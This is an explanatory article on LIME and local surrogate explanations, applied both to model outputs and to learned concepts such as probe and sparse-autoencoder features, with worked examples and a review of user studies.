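# LIME and local surrogate explanations, for model outputs and for learned concepts

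## What is a local surrogate explanation, and what is a learned concept?

A local surrogate explanation accounts for a single output of a complex machine-learning model. To produce one, an analyst alters the input in many small ways, records the number the model returns each time, and fits a much simpler model to imitate those numbers. This simpler model is the local surrogate, and its few weights are the explanation. The best-known such method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

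Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain model outputs. A neural network also computes many intermediate numbers, and some of them track properties that people have words for, such as whether a picture contains stripes. Researchers call these properties concepts, and a surrogate can approximate the measured strength of a concept as easily as it can approximate an output.

### A model as a function

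A trained model is a function f. For a spam filter, the input x is a message and f(x) is the probability that the message is spam. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse". LIME explains each class separately, so each explanation concerns a single number. The explained function is whichever number-valued function the surrogate imitates.

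Training sets a model's parameters, which are the constants in its formula. Anyone with access to the model can read them all and redo the arithmetic behind any answer, but this rarely helps them understand the answer. Even a linear model, which just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can be hard to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a reader to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. The features may also mean nothing to a reader. For example, many text classifiers use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand in for words.

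Neural networks add a further difficulty, because a parameter's effect depends on the input. For example, one small building block might compute 2a − 3b from inputs a and b, then replace a negative result with zero. When a = 1 and b = 0, it returns 2, and a small increase in a increases the result. When a = 0 and b = 1, it returns 0, and a small change in a has no effect, even though the parameter on a is still 2. A large network combines millions of such parameters, so a list of them does little to explain why one message went to the spam folder.

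LIME therefore describes the input in terms of interpretable components, parts that a person can recognise and that an analyst can keep or remove. In a text these are usually words. In an image they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, since a single pixel seldom changes anything. A perturbation is a copy of the input with some components removed or replaced, and its mask z is the list of ones and zeros that records which components remain. The usual local surrogate is a weighted sum over the mask:

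g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each weight estimates how much the presence of one component raises or lowers the value of the explained function. An explanation that gives one number per component is a feature attribution. In an example from the chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's web textbook on interpretable machine learning, a deep decision tree gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of spam. Of the three components in the explanation, "channel!" has a large positive weight and the other two have weights of zero.

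The choice of components limits what any such explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of present and absent superpixels can't convey it.

### Two distinctions: local and global, fidelity and faithfulness

A global surrogate approximates a model over the whole range of its inputs. Someone might fit a short decision tree to a spam filter's decisions on a year of mail and learn that "winner" and "free" matter most. That tree would do little to explain why the filter binned a landlord's message containing neither word. A local surrogate, fitted only to the filter's decisions on altered copies of that message, might show that the filter reacted to "deposit". Because it is fitted so narrowly, it would not be a guide to the next message. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features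 that are important globally may not be important in the local context, and vice versa.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the explained function on perturbations. Faithfulness is a stronger property, because it requires the explanation to name what the model relies on. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a woman reads the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Her neighbour notices that, for a month, she takes it exactly when the pavement is wet at eight o'clock. His rule has perfect fidelity over that month, but it is unfaithful because she never looks at the pavement. It will fail on the first dry morning when rain is forecast for noon.

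Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify the assumption that lets people treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The umbrella example contradicts half of this, since the same predictions came from different reasoning. The other half is still useful because it implies that a surrogate must match the model's outputs to be a good account of the model, though matching them is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg also complain that the literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near the input, which is fidelity in the sense above.

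People also confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The judge's own opinion of the explanation can't test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether it was faithful would already understand the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore requires a check that could refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods that explain nothing about the model, because their output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short of the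 full model loses something, and that the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### Layers, activations and what it means to represent a concept

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear step (commonly replacing negative values with zero), and passes the new list on. The numbers in the list are activations, and each position in it is a neuron. The whole list is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. We can split the network at a chosen layer and write it as f(x) = r(h(x)), where h is everything up to the split and r is the rest.

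*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. On this definition, whether a picture is striped does not depend on any network. A layer represents the concept "striped" in a weak sense if some readout e, applied to the layer's activations h(x), approximates the concept, so that e(h(x)) is high for striped pictures and low for others. The readout's output is called the concept score.

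There is also a strong sense, in which the rest of the network uses that information. A concept learned in the weak sense may not be learned in the strong sense. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat a warning that a readout trained separately from the network may pick up a correlation between activations and the concept that the network never uses.

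A concept in a layer may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction across many neurons. Network dissection tests single neurons by comparing the parts of an image where a neuron is strongly active with outlines of, say, birds' heads, and labels the neuron "head" if they overlap enough. Many neurons are hard to label this way because they are active for several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) addresses a proposed cause, called superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable while only a few properties are present at once. If this explanation is right, a concept corresponds to a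 direction across many neurons, and searching one neuron at a time will miss it.

### Three sources of a concept score

The easiest way to get a learned concept is with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations after the network itself has been trained. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run two sets of images through the network, one showing the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and one chosen at random. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space, pointing towards the striped examples. The concept score of an input x is v · h(x) + b, where v is the CAV, h(x) is the layer's activations and b is a constant. The score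 grows as the activations move further to the striped side. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

CAVs are easy to produce but can be meaningless, since even a randomly chosen set of images yields one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard any concept whose results are inconsistent. A consistent CAV can still represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had at least partly captured business clothing.

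In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts are built into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer to have exactly one neuron per named concept, and train each neuron to match human labels for its concept. The output then depends on the input only through this layer. For knee x-rays they used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and for 200 species of bird they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and see whether the predicted severity changes. The design guarantees that the rest of the network has access to the concept score, which is uncertain with a probe.

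The scores also match the labels better. On the birds, Koh and colleagues report concept errors of about 3 per cent for bottleneck models, against 9 per cent for linear probes on an ordinary network. The bottleneck models had a somewhat higher error on the species itself, between 20 and 24 per cent against the ordinary network's 17.5, but did at least as well on the x-rays. However, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, because the original annotations were noisy. A crow whose wings are out of sight therefore still counts as black-winged, and a network can score well on "black wings" by recognising crows.

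Both of these approaches need someone to choose the concepts and label examples. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a separate network that learns to take an activation vector apart and put it back together. Its encoder turns the vector a into a much longer list of numbers s₁, s₂, … sₘ, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of a as

â = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

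where each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space and b is a constant vector. Training penalises the gap between â and a, and it also penalises the total size of the s values, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction with its coefficient is a feature, and the coefficient sᵢ can serve as a concept score if the feature turns out to correspond to something nameable.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But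 about 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Features get their names only after they are learned, and the names are guesses. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly refers to "candidate" feature directions. Cunningham and colleagues tested such names by having a language model describe each feature from samples of text, then use the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one layer, the best score was 0.57, for a feature concerned mainly with the number 5. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. Even a good name doesn't establish that a feature is a representation in the strong sense.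 Templeton and colleagues showed that changing some features changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, but they concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features capture the model's computations.

### Two questions about one input

Suppose a photograph shows an animal behind a slatted fence. A classifier labels it "zebra", and a probe on one of the classifier's middle layers returns a high score for "striped". The label may have come mostly from the head and mane and the stripe score mostly from the fence, or the animal's flanks may have produced both. Because the label and the score can depend on different parts of the image, explaining one does not explain the other.

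Kim and colleagues built their CAVs to test how a concept affects a model's output. Their test, TCAV, moves the activations a little way along the concept's direction and records whether the score for "zebra" rises, then reports the fraction of zebra images for which it does. It does not examine the parts of any image. CAR, a 2022 method that Kůr and colleagues include in their survey, does examine which input features support the detection of a concept. Finding which parts of a photograph drove the output therefore requires separate evidence from finding which parts drove the concept score.

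## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME would explain the label "zebra" and the score for the concept "striped" in the same steps. Ribeiro and colleagues described these steps for model outputs and illustrated them with a picture of a tree frog in O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. LIME greyed out random selections of superpixels and recorded the classifier's probability of "tree frog" for each altered picture. It then fitted a weighted sum that predicted the probability from which superpixels were visible, giving more influence to pictures with less greyed out. The superpixels with the largest positive weights mainly covered the frog's face.

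The same classifier also gave some probability to "pool table". In the separate fit for this class, the important regions were the frog's hands and eyes, which the article compares to billiard balls on a green background. That comparison is the writers' guess, since the fit returns only regions and weights, not the reason a region matters.

### Masks and altered copies

An input with d components has 2ᵈ possible masks. A ten-word sentence has 1,024, few enough to try them all, but a picture with 100 superpixels has about 10³⁰. LIME therefore uses a random sample. The public LIME package's documentation gives default sample sizes of 5,000 for texts and tables and 1,000 for images.

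To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes copies of the text with words removed. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, then which ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes this scheme in detail. Each number from one to the total is equally likely, so a review with ten distinct words loses one of them in about a tenth of the copies and all of them in another tenth. LIME removes every occurrence of a repeated word together, so if "good" appears ten times, each copy contains all ten or none.

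The package can also treat each position in the text as a separate component, replacing each word it removes with a meaningless placeholder. Its documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order. Practically every modern language model does, although many classifiers in 2016 did not.

LIME turns each mask z into an input for the model, x_z, which is a copy of x that keeps only the components marked 1. For the sentence "I hate this movie", Ribeiro's blog post on *LIME* lists copies such as "I this movie" and "I hate". The model converts each copy into its own features, such as word embeddings, and returns the number f(x_z).

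The result is a table with one row per copy, holding the mask and the model's output. Molnar's chapter *LIME* shows five such rows for the YouTube comment about a Christmas song. The three copies without "channel!" have a spam probability of 0.17 and the two copies with it have 0.99, regardless of which other words are missing. The effect of "channel!" is easy to see in those five rows. When a text has dozens of words and the model responds to several of them, the surrogate is used to summarize the rows.

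The running time depends on the number of copies and how long the model takes to process each one, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

### Weights for nearby copies

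A copy with one word missing is better evidence about the model's behaviour near the original than a copy with one word left. LIME therefore gives each copy the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, x_z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance for images and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, for text. The package uses cosine distance for both and measures it between masks. The distance is 1 minus the square root of the share of components that the copy keeps. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the default settings gives a copy a weight of 0.98 if it keeps nine words out of ten, 0.50 if it keeps five, and 0.02 if it keeps one. Copies with no words left make up a tenth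 of the sample, but each has a weight of 0.0003, so they barely affect the fit.

These weights depend only on how many words are missing, so deleting "the" takes a copy exactly as far from the original as deleting "not". Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, although a different width can reverse the sign of a word's weight.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the solution of a minimisation problem:

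ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the input x, and G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small decision trees. "Argmin" means the model g in G for which the bracketed expression is smallest. The loss L measures how badly g imitates the explained function f on the copies, and πₓ is the weight given to each copy. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity, which could be measured by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. Without this penalty, the best-fitting surrogate might use hundreds of words.

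For the loss they use the weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))²

For each sampled mask, LIME squares the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies the result by the copy's weight. The loss is the sum of these products. A gap of 0.2 adds 0.039 to the loss if the copy's weight is 0.98, but only 0.0004 if it is 0.01.

The general formula allows many kinds of surrogate, but Ribeiro and colleagues tried only weighted sums with at most K non-zero weights. They enforced this limit by setting Ω to zero for K or fewer non-zero weights and to infinity for more. This limit makes an exact solution impractical. Finding the best 10 superpixels out of 100 would require comparing about 17 trillion subsets.

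LIME approximates the solution with a procedure called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a regression method that adds a penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) to the loss. When λ is very large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, components acquire non-zero weights, and K-Lasso stops when K of them have done so. It keeps those K components but discards their weights, because the penalty has pulled the weights towards zero. A second fit, by weighted least squares on the K chosen components, produces the weights that the reader sees.

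The package chooses components differently from the paper. When the user asks for six or fewer, it adds them to the surrogate one at a time, a method called forward selection. For a longer explanation, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest weights. It also offers the Lasso as an option. By default, the final fit is a ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, but Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this penalty is negligible with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words. The package also fits an intercept w₀, which the paper's formula leaves out.

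### Four scores for "not good"

Suppose a sentiment model scores text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and we want to explain its score for "not good". Keeping or removing each of the two words gives only four masks, so we can use them all instead of sampling. The table shows the model's score for each text beside the prediction of the best-fitting weighted sum, with all four texts counting equally.

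| Text | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

With every mask present once and equally weighted, least squares gives each word the difference between the average score with the word and the average score without it. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove an equivalent formula for LIME on images when the kernel width is very large. The texts with "not" average 0.2 and the texts without it average 0.7, so its weight is −0.50. The texts with "good" average 0.5 and those without it 0.4, so its weight is +0.10. The surrogate's average must also equal the model's average of 0.45, which requires an intercept of 0.65:

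g = 0.65 − 0.50 · not + 0.10 · good

Each of the surrogate's four predictions is off by 0.15, so the squared errors add up to 0.09. The squared deviations of the four scores from their average add up to 0.35. R², the share of the variation that the surrogate accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.35, or about 0.74.

The surrogate's errors have a pattern. The model's score is lower than the surrogate's when both words are present or both are absent, and higher when exactly one is present. No other weights would fit better, because a weighted sum must give "good" the same effect whether or not "not" is present. In the model, adding "good" to an empty text raises the score by 0.4, but adding it after "not" lowers the score by 0.2. The surrogate's weight of +0.10 for "good" is the average of these two effects. This weight has the wrong sign for the text being explained, "not good", because deleting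 "good" from it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3.

An exact formula for the model needs a term for the combination of the two words:

f = 0.5 − 0.2 · not + 0.4 · good − 0.6 · not · good

The last term is an interaction, which contributes only when both words are present, and the surrogate has no such term. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is, apart from sampling noise, the sum of their separate explanations. In this small example, that holds exactly. The weighted sum that best fits the interaction alone has an intercept of +0.15 and a weight of −0.3 on each word. Adding these to the other terms changes the intercept from 0.5 to 0.65 and the word weights from −0.2 to −0.5 and from +0.4 to +0.1. The remaining error of 0.15 in each row is a quarter of the interaction's size.

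The leftover error therefore shows that the two words interact. It is negative for "not good", so the model scores the words together lower than the surrogate's separate weights imply. We can tell this because the table covers every combination of just two words. In a review of fifty words, a low R² would show that the weighted sum misses something, but not which words are involved.

To choose a single word in this example, K-Lasso starts with a high λ and lowers it. "Not" gets a non-zero weight once λ drops below 1, and "good" would follow below 0.2. At λ = 0.4, the Lasso weight for "not" is −0.30. The second fit, which has no penalty, restores it to −0.50, with an intercept of 0.70. This one-word surrogate has an R² of 0.71, so leaving out "good" lowers R² by only 0.03, even though "good" on its own has the highest score in the table.

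Readers often use the weights to predict how the model's output will change when words are removed. In his blog post, Ribeiro describes a newsgroup message with a 0.57 probability of "atheism", in which the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. He reports that removing both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The same method is less accurate for "not good", where the surrogate implies that removing "not" raises the score by 0.50, but the model's score rises by 0.80.

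The package would give the four texts unequal influence. About half its random copies would be empty, each with a weight of 0.0003, and the rest would contain one word, each with a weight of about 0.50. The full text would appear only once, because the package includes the original as the first row of its sample.

### Images and tables

The package uses an algorithm called quickshift to group pixels into superpixels by colour and position. Garreau and Mardaoui explain that LIME then tosses a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to keep it, which differs from the scheme for text. With 100 superpixels, about 96 per cent of the copies keep between 40 and 60 of them, and a copy with only one or two missing almost never occurs. The surrogate for an image, though called local, therefore describes how the model behaves when about half the picture is missing.

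For images, LIME also has to fill in the superpixels it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. The package uses the average colour of each removed superpixel, unless the user picks a colour. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after this replacement, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that it could receive a weight near zero even if it is important for the prediction.

The public package also handles tables of data, which the original method did not cover. A model of wine quality needs a number for every wine's phenol content, so LIME can't delete that column. Instead, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the package divides each column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. For a wine with a lot of phenol, the interpretable component is "phenol content in the top quarter". To make an altered copy, LIME picks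 one of the four ranges at random for each column, then draws a value from a bell curve that matches the training data in that range and is cut off at the range's edges. The mask has a 1 for each column where the copy falls in the same range as the original, which happens a quarter of the time. For columns that hold categories, such as grape variety, LIME draws a category according to its frequency in the training data, and the mask records whether it matches the original.

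A copy's weight falls with the number of columns in which its range differs from the original's. At the default kernel width, which is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, a copy that differs in every column still has a weight of about 0.41. The neighbourhood of a single wine therefore extends over the whole range of the training data.

Both the sampling and the weights depend only on the ranges, so two wines that fall in the same range on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. The weight for "phenol content in the top quarter" compares copies in that quarter with copies in the other three, so a positive weight doesn't imply that slightly more phenol would raise the score.

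Garreau and von Luxburg find that LIME behaves sensibly on simple models. If a model ignores a column, LIME gives that column a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. If the model is a weighted sum of its columns, each LIME weight is proportional to the corresponding weight in the model.

### Choosing explanations for a whole model

Judging a whole model requires looking at several explanations, but a person has patience for only a limited number. Ribeiro and colleagues call this number B and propose a procedure, submodular pick, for choosing the B explanations that together show the most about the model.

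The procedure first explains every input in a collection. It arranges the results in a matrix W with a row for each input and a column for each component, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of component j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. For text, the overall importance of component j is the square root of its column total:

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The square root keeps common words from swamping the rest. A word that appears with the same weight in 100 explanations is ten times as important as a word that appears in one. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of all the components that have a non-zero weight in at least one of them:

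c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0]

Submodular pick is meant to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest coverage. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large collection. Submodular pick therefore builds the set greedily, adding at each step the explanation that increases coverage most.

Suppose a spam filter has flagged three messages and B is 2. The explanation of the first message gives "free" a weight of 0.20 and "winner" 0.25. The second gives "free" 0.16, and the third gives "deposit" 0.16. The importance of "free" is √0.36 = 0.6, that of "winner" is 0.5 and that of "deposit" is 0.4. The first message covers a total importance of 1.1, so the greedy method picks it first. The second message covers 0.6 on its own but now adds nothing, because "free" is already covered. The third adds 0.4, so the method picks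 it next.

Coverage is submodular, which means the gain from adding an explanation can only stay the same or shrink as the set grows. For such functions, the greedy method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible value.

Coverage depends only on whether a component has a non-zero weight, so a weight of 0.01 covers a word as completely as a weight of 0.50. The limit of K components reduces this problem, since most words in each explanation have a weight of exactly zero. The loss of the signs is harder to justify. If "deposit" counts towards spam in one message and against it in another, the second explanation would be worth seeing, but the formula treats "deposit" as already covered.

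Submodular pick also needs components that mean the same thing from one input to the next, as the word "free" does across messages. Superpixels don't meet this requirement, because the twelfth superpixel of one photograph is unrelated to the twelfth of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as their colours, but did not develop the idea. The procedure can also require many queries to the model. By default, the package explains a random sample of 1,000 inputs to choose five, which takes five million queries at 5,000 copies per explanation.

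### Causes that a list of weights cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. One is that the chosen components may be unable to express the cause of a prediction, such as the sepia tone of photographs labelled "retro". If LIME fills each gap with the average colour of the missing superpixel, every copy is still sepia, so the model's output hardly changes and all the weights are close to zero. If LIME fills the gaps with grey, each gap removes a little of the sepia, and the weights may spread over the whole picture roughly in proportion to area. Neither set of weights shows that tone caused the prediction.

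A larger sample would not help, because no mask changes only the tone. An analyst could add a component for tone, with a copy of the photograph in neutral colours as its "off" state, but would first have to suspect that the tone mattered, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

The other limit is that the surrogate, a weighted sum, may be unable to explain the model faithfully if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. "Not good" is a small example of this. Garreau and Mardaoui study a more extreme one, an artificial model that returns 1 if every pixel in a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME on it with an image of a handwritten digit, blacking out the missing superpixels. When the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. When the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With four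 superpixels, each weight is therefore only about 0.125, even though hiding any one of the four changes the output from 1 to 0.

The explanation picks out the right superpixels, which Garreau and Mardaoui reasonably count as a success, but its weights are poor estimates of how much each superpixel matters. If all copies count equally, the surrogate with four superpixels predicts about 0.31 for the unaltered image, where the model returns 1, and its R² is about 0.27. A reader who takes 0.125 as the effect of removing one superpixel would underestimate that effect by a factor of eight.

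Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. They add that the estimate could help in choosing a different family of surrogates. For example, a decision tree with two levels would reproduce all four "not good" scores exactly. They left other families for future work because weighted sums had performed well in their experiments. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) still identify overly simple surrogates as a source of poor fidelity in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants.

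The package returns R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. The prediction matters at least as much as R², because R² summarizes the fit over thousands of altered copies and the user asked about one input. For "not good", the surrogate predicts 0.25, while the model's score is 0.1.

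## Does LIME help people find a model's faults?

A surrogate can fit a model closely and still be of no use to the person who reads it. Its usefulness depends on the task. An engineer may suspect that an x-ray classifier relies on the tag a hospital prints in the corner of each image, and want to check. Another may suspect no fault but hope that explanations will reveal any that exist. A bank clerk who works alongside a model may only want to predict its decision on the next application. Researchers have tested people on all of these tasks, though not always with LIME.

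### Experiments without people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose reasoning they already knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions (weighted sums converted to probabilities) to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, and restricted each model to at most 10 words in any one review. LIME named 10 words per review, and its explanations included over 90 per cent of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and for reviews of both books and DVDs. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, where deleting a single word often has no effect.

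This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words when a model uses only a few. It does not show that the weights are accurate. They can be far too small even when LIME picks the right components, as with the shape spread over four superpixels. The models were also much simpler than the ones people need LIME to explain.

In two further experiments, a short program simulated the user. In one, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The program distrusted a prediction if removing the same features changed the surrogate's prediction. Its judgements were more accurate with LIME than with any of three other methods, on every model they tried.

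For the other, they added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had pairs within 0.1 per cent of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5 per cent apart in test accuracy. An analyst could not choose between them from validation results alone. Across 800 runs, the program picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the deletion method.

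In both experiments, the program could recognise a bad feature as soon as it appeared in an explanation. The results therefore show that LIME's explanations contain the information needed to catch such features, but not that a person would notice them.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The experiments with people began with a naturally occurring fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier learned to use such words, along with the names of frequent posters. It was right on 94.0 per cent of test messages from the same newsgroups. A second classifier, trained after they removed many of these words, was right on only 88.6 per cent.

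To find out which classifier would work better outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier scored 57.3 per cent on these pages, not much better than chance, and the cleaned one scored 69.0 per cent. Anyone who relied on the newsgroup test would have chosen the worse classifier.

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning then saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. They chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with the deletion method, and submodular pick with a random choice of messages, using 100 people for each of the four combinations. Most people in each group chose correctly. People chose correctly more often with LIME than with the deletion method, and much more often with submodular pick than with random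 choice.

This design supports those two comparisons, but no group read the messages without explanations, so we can't tell how much people gained from having any explanation at all. The question also made the task easier, because people asked to choose the better of two classifiers already know that one is worse. An engineer with a single model doesn't have that information.

In the next experiment, workers saw ten explanations from the worse classifier and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people did the first round. In the second round, five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and in the third, five more worked on each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average,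 so repairing a classifier over three rounds took about 11 minutes of work. With submodular pick, an average sequence of three rounds removed 200 words, 174 of which had been selected by at least half of the workers.

This is the most persuasive of the original experiments because it measured success by whether the classifier improved, not by people's opinions of it. The experiment worked because any reader can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A layperson could not judge in the same way whether a model of kidney disease should use a patient's phosphate level.

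### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent readers judged whether each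 student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, and the explanations probably contributed to them. But no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint that they had missed something. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of LIME.

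The fault was also very easy to find. Snow fills whole superpixels, everyone recognises it, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. Nearly half the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. If the classifier had relied on sepia tone, the same procedure would have shown them nothing useful.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining image models, repeats the husky and wolf task with controls. It used the same network, similar pictures and 242 participants, who had to predict the classifier's decisions after a training phase. One group trained with explanations and another without. A third group saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous in each picture, unrelated to the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier than no maps at all. Since highlighting the wrong part of a picture does harm, such a study needs this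 control as well as a group without explanations.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the other task, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

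Earlier studies had often asked people to predict the model's output for the same input that the explanation described. That is too easy with LIME, because adding up the weights and the intercept gives roughly the model's output. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict outputs for inputs other than the ones explained. They also used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so that people could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

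With a model that used a table of census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, the gain was 0.99 points, with an interval from about −9 to 11. The researchers tested five explanation methods on both kinds of data, and of the ten combinations, only LIME on tables clearly improved accuracy.

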